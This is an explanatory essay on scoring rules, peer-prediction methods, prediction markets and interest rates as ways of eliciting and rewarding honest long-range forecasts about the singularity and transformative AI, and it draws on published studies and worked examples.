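Someone who publishes a careless date for the singularity usually faces no consequences, because nobody can check the date for decades. On short-term questions, organisers can wait for the answer, score everyone's forecasts and pay the people who did well. They still have to choose the scoring rule carefully, because some rules reward exaggeration.

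### The Brier score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known score in 1950. It is the squared distance between the forecast and what happened:

Brier score = (p − x)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but says *p*. The score she should expect is

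q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She can't change the last term, and the squared term is zero only if *p* equals *q*, so she does best by saying what she believes. If she believes the probability is 0.7, her expected score is 0.21 if she says 0.7, 0.25 if she says 0.9 and 0.30 if she claims to be certain. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

Other scores that look just as sensible lack this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between *p* and *x*, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for an honest answer and only 0.30 for claiming certainty.

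The proof assumes that people care only about their average score. Someone who dislikes risk can guarantee a score of 0.25 by forecasting 0.5. Offerman et al. (2009), in *Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, therefore correct people's answers for their attitude to risk. A prize for only the best few forecasters encourages people to exaggerate instead, since a bold forecast is more likely to win.

A much bigger problem is that the formula needs a value for the outcome, *x*. If people in 2045 can't agree on whether a singularity has happened, the score can't be calculated. A forecast about 2100 can't be scored until then, and Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that payments in the far future are a weak incentive to be accurate now.

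He also describes a manager who wants to know the chance that his firm will go bankrupt but can pay the forecaster only if it survives. Only the (1 − q)p² part of her expected penalty then matters to her, and it is smallest when *p* is zero. She therefore does best to say that bankruptcy is impossible, whatever she believes. The same incentive applies to anyone who forecasts human extinction for money.

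Proper scoring still works if organisers check only some of the answers, as long as the chance of a check doesn't depend on the answer. An organiser who asks forecasters whether AI will run the research at ten companies by 2030 could audit one company at random. This would save money, but the audit would still have to wait until 2030.

### Predicting what another team will say

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues suggest paying people for predicting other forecasters' answers instead of the event. An organiser recruits people with good records, divides them into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to try hard to find the truth, she should do the same.

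Lazy teams could also win, though. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century and win a prize only if they all agree. They could all say zero without thinking, or all say 500 million after serious work. Either agreement is stable, because anyone who changes her answer alone loses the prize. Two of them have to do the work only if they know that the third always does it.

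In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the method by asking 1,284 people ten questions about the end of that month, on subjects such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They randomly divided people into three groups of similar size. One group could win money for a good Brier score, another for coming close to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters, and the third by luck.

On the main measure of accuracy, the first two groups did almost equally well, and both beat the third by nearly a fifth of a standard deviation. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group.

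That is a good result for a method that doesn't use the outcome. But Lehmann notes that these people were predicting the answers of superforecasters, whom they probably considered better than themselves, so those answers were a natural stand-in for the truth. Two equally skilled teams predicting each other's answers have less reason to treat them that way.

The second study used two such teams, each of about a dozen proven forecasters. In the summer of 2020 they estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how 13 different policies would change the number. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Nobody can check that ranking directly, but the forecasts of total deaths were too low:

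| | Median forecast | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 280,000 | just under 379,000 |
| 2021 | 110,212 | just under 317,000 by 29 September |

The error for 2020 was within the range the forecasters thought plausible, but the error for 2021 was much larger. As with RAND's Delphi panels, agreement did not guarantee accuracy, and here each team had a financial incentive to agree with the other.

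The main worry about reciprocal scoring is that it rewards people for guessing the conventional opinion. Karger and colleagues model a forecaster who cares both about the truth and about the prize. Her best answer is a weighted average:

answer = (α · her own belief + π · the median she expects) / (α + π)

where α is how much she cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize. Suppose she gives a singularity by 2045 a 60 per cent chance but expects the other team to say 20 per cent. If the prize matters three times as much to her as the truth, she should answer 30 per cent. A larger prize would bring her even closer to 20.

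Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with good records have little reason to expect each other to be biased. But in an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 study, seven of the 19 respondents said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. They put the average difference at 15 per cent.

Private information causes similar trouble. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10 per cent chance of finding a useful article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5 per cent (0.9⁵⁰). But some of the best evidence about AI is inside companies. An employee who has seen an unreleased model can't expect the other team to know about it, so she earns more by leaving it out of her forecast.

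*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, nevertheless recommends the method for long-range questions. The hope, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains, is that separate teams will naturally settle on the most accurate answer. On the singularity, teams could more easily settle on other answers, such as Kurzweil's 2045 or whatever date Metaculus shows that day.

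### Answers that are more popular than people expect

In 2004, the economist and psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a method meant to reward people who know something that most others don't. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each possible answer. The method rewards accurate predictions and gives a bonus for choosing an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted.

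For example, suppose you ask 100 people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Sixty say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and on average they expect 90 per cent of people to say yes. The other 40 say no, because they know the capital is Harrisburg. They also know that many people get this wrong, so they expect 70 per cent to say yes.

| | Average prediction | Actual share | Bonus: ln(actual / predicted) |
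|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 82% | 60% | −0.31 |
| No | 18% | 40% | +0.80 |

(Prelec's full formula averages the predictions slightly differently.) The people who said no get the bonus, even though they were outvoted and the organiser never checked the correct answer.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, turned the same idea into a rule for combining answers, which is to choose the "surprisingly popular" one, meaning the answer that more people give than respondents predict. In their example, people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Perhaps 90 per cent would say yes if it were, and 60 per cent would if it weren't. People who aren't sure whether it is the capital will predict a share between 60 and 90 per cent. It isn't, so only 60 per cent say yes, which is fewer than predicted, and the rule chooses "no".

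In a test on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48 per cent for state capitals but only 14 per cent for general knowledge.

Somebody could already know the answers to all of those items, but nobody knows who will win next week's game. In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) tested the rule on future events. The table shows the share of correct predictions among people who knew the subject well, next to the forecasts of the statistics website FiveThirtyEight.

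| | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|
| American football, 216 games | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| American elections in 2018, 110 races | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| Basketball, 465 games | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

The rule's advantage over a majority vote was small, and for football it disappeared when Rutchick and colleagues included everyone. An ordinary statistical forecast did better every time.

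The singularity is an even harder case. Suppose 30 per cent of AI researchers expect one by 2045, but on average researchers predict that only 15 per cent of their colleagues will say so. "Yes" is then surprisingly popular, so the rule would choose it. It would do so whether the 30 per cent know something their colleagues don't, or opinion has shifted quickly, as it did around 2023, and most researchers haven't noticed.

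Prelec and colleagues acknowledge part of this limit. They claim only that ideal respondents will reach the best answer the available evidence allows, and suggest adding "given current evidence" to questions about the future.

The evidence for the truth serum as a way of paying people is also weaker than it looks. Lehmann found that most experiments never explained the scoring and just told people that honest answers would earn them the most. This assurance works well. In one experiment, people who really had to pay donated 44 per cent of their earnings. Those who didn't have to pay said they would donate 77 per cent, or 47 per cent if they had heard the assurance. But this shows the effect of the assurance, and people might have reacted the same way if no scoring formula had existed.

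When researchers used the serum for long-range forecasts of energy prices, the scores made little sense. For the price of oil in Australia, experts who expected a rise of either 11 to 25 per cent or at least 51 per cent scored well, but those who expected something in between got a negative score.

### Twenty-four years is a long time to wait for a dollar

Prediction markets pay out according to real events. In a typical market, a "yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens and a "no" contract pays $1 if it doesn't, so the two together cost about $1. If "yes" trades at 30 cents, people usually read the price as a 30 per cent chance that the event will happen.

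That reading fails for distant events. At 4 per cent interest, a dollar paid in 24 years is worth 1 / 1.04²⁴, or about 39 cents, today. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of a singularity by the end of 2050. On a contract that pays a dollar then, she should pay at most 19.5 cents for "yes", and the same for "no". She would buy "yes" if it cost less than 19.5 cents, and "no" if "yes" cost more than 80.5 cents. At any price in between, she does better by leaving her money in the bank, so she has no reason to correct the price even if it is badly wrong.

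An exchange can pay interest on traders' deposits so that they don't lose returns while waiting for the outcome. A trader could also buy now and sell in a year if opinion has moved toward her view, but then she is betting on what other traders will think.

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that rewards forecasters by comparing their forecasts with the final forecast instead of the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the last few forecasters get a flat fee, and everyone else is paid according to whether they moved the forecast towards the final one. Someone who raised the forecast from 20 to 30 per cent gains money if the final one is 35 per cent and loses money if it is 15.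 The final forecaster has seen everyone else's forecasts, so her answer should be a fair substitute for the truth.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that each forecaster does best by being honest if everyone else is. The proof assumes that forecasters start from the same prior beliefs and differ only in the information they have received since. Perfectly rational people who met this assumption would end up agreeing if they kept exchanging opinions. The assumption looks badly wrong for AI, because the sceptics and concerned experts in the eight-week collaboration of 2023 exchanged arguments at length and still disagreed by a factor of more than a hundred.

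The experiments are also weak. In one that Lehmann describes, people estimated the share of black balls in an urn, and a market that paid out based on its own closing price did as well as an ordinary one. But so few participants passed a comprehension check that the group may not have known which kind of market they were in.

### What is money worth afterwards?

Even a market that pays interest has a further problem, because a dollar may be worth more or less after a singularity than without one. Let *v* be its value to a trader after a singularity, compared with its value if there hasn't been one. If she believes the chance is *q*, the highest price she should pay for "yes" is

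qv / (qv + 1 − q)

If she gives a singularity a 50 per cent chance but expects machines to make almost everything free afterwards, *v* might be 0.2, and she should pay no more than 17 cents. If she instead expects to lose her job to a machine and live off her savings, *v* might be 3, and she should pay up to 75 cents. The market price could therefore be either 17 or 75 cents even if every trader puts the chance at 50 per cent.

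A believer and a sceptic can avoid part of the problem if the sceptic pays first. The sceptic gives the believer $100 today, and the believer repays a larger sum in 2050 if there has been no singularity. At 4 per cent interest, a sceptic who gives a singularity a 5 per cent chance needs at least $270 back. A believer who gives it a 50 per cent chance should be willing to promise up to about $513. Any sum in between suits both of them, if the sceptic trusts the believer to still have the money in 2050.

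### Reading the date from interest rates

This bet is really a loan, and people already borrow and lend trillions of dollars for 30 years at a time. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this fact to ask what investors believe about transformative AI, meaning AI that would either greatly speed up economic growth or destroy humanity. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.)

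If people expect to be much richer in twenty years, they have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. If they expect to be dead, they have no reason to save either. In both cases lenders become scarce and real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise. A common textbook formula is

r ≈ δ + γg + h

where δ measures impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people, and *h* is the yearly chance of extinction. With δ at 1 per cent and γ at 1, growth of 2 per cent gives an interest rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 11 per cent gives 12 per cent. A 2 per cent yearly risk of extinction would add two points to either.

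A long-term interest rate is roughly the average of the yearly rates that investors expect. If they were sure that an 11 per cent boom would start in 20 years, the 30-year rate should already be about 6 per cent, the average of 20 years at 3 per cent and 10 years at 12 per cent.

Actual rates were far lower. Chow and colleagues cited real rates of 1.6 per cent on ten-year American bonds and −2.4 per cent on a 50-year British bond sold in 2021. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or the markets were badly wrong. They pointed out that if the markets were wrong, people who expected transformative AI soon could profit by borrowing cheaply or betting that rates would rise.

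Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) discusses one objection, which is that economic growth can take different forms. If people expect more of the goods they already have, they may well want to spend now. But if they expect AI to soon produce a treatment that adds twenty healthy years to their lives, they might save everything they can to buy it.

Interest rates could also be ordinary because investors take seriously both a chance of rapid growth, which raises rates, and a chance of long stagnation, which lowers them. And few people who fear extinction seem to respond by taking out large loans, perhaps because they prefer to plan for survival, the only case in which their plans matter.

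The results of two models by the economist Caleb Maresca depend heavily on their assumptions. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that AI will take over people's work and that the richest households will control most of the AI. In the model, people therefore compete to be wealthy when AI arrives, which raises one-year interest rates to 10–16 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent without this competition.

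His newer paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), reaches nearly the opposite result. In that model, growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent a year, but the risk-free interest rate falls almost to zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 to more than 20 per cent, and long-term bond yields fall slightly. This could happen if workers who fear for their wages want safe savings even during a boom.

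If the newer model is right, low bond yields provide almost no evidence about when investors expect AI. High yields would be ambiguous too, because large government deficits and corporate borrowing to build data centres can also raise them.

### What someone could try today

All of these methods are available now, but they would measure different things.

| Method | A possible use | What it would measure |
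|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Forecasts of crux events with answers by 2028 | Accuracy about the next two years |
| Reciprocal scoring | Two teams predict each other's median chance of explosive growth by 2045 | What careful forecasters expect other careful forecasters to conclude |
| Truth serum or "surprisingly popular" rule | AI researchers give an answer and predict their colleagues' answers | Whether a view is more common than researchers realise |
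| Self-resolving market | Forecasters revise one another's chance of an intelligence explosion | Where a series of forecasters settles |
| Bet with early payment | A believer and a sceptic agree on a sum to repay in 2050 | How much two people will risk on their views |
| Interest rates | Economists follow yields on long-term bonds | Expectations about growth, danger, wages and government debt, all mixed together |

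Only the Brier score and the bet check answers against what happens. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 ways of paying people without such a check and doesn't yet recommend any of them for use in science, policy or business.

The question about colleagues is worth adding to the next large survey of AI researchers, even without a payment. Answering it would take each person less than a minute, and the answers would show whether researchers who expect an intelligence explosion are rarer or more common than their colleagues think.

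An organiser could also use reciprocal scoring to ask two teams about 20 events due by 2028 and a question about 2045, paying each team for how well it predicts the other's answers. In 2028 she could check whether the teams tended to be right about the 20 events when they agreed. If they didn't, she would have little reason to trust their agreement about 2045.
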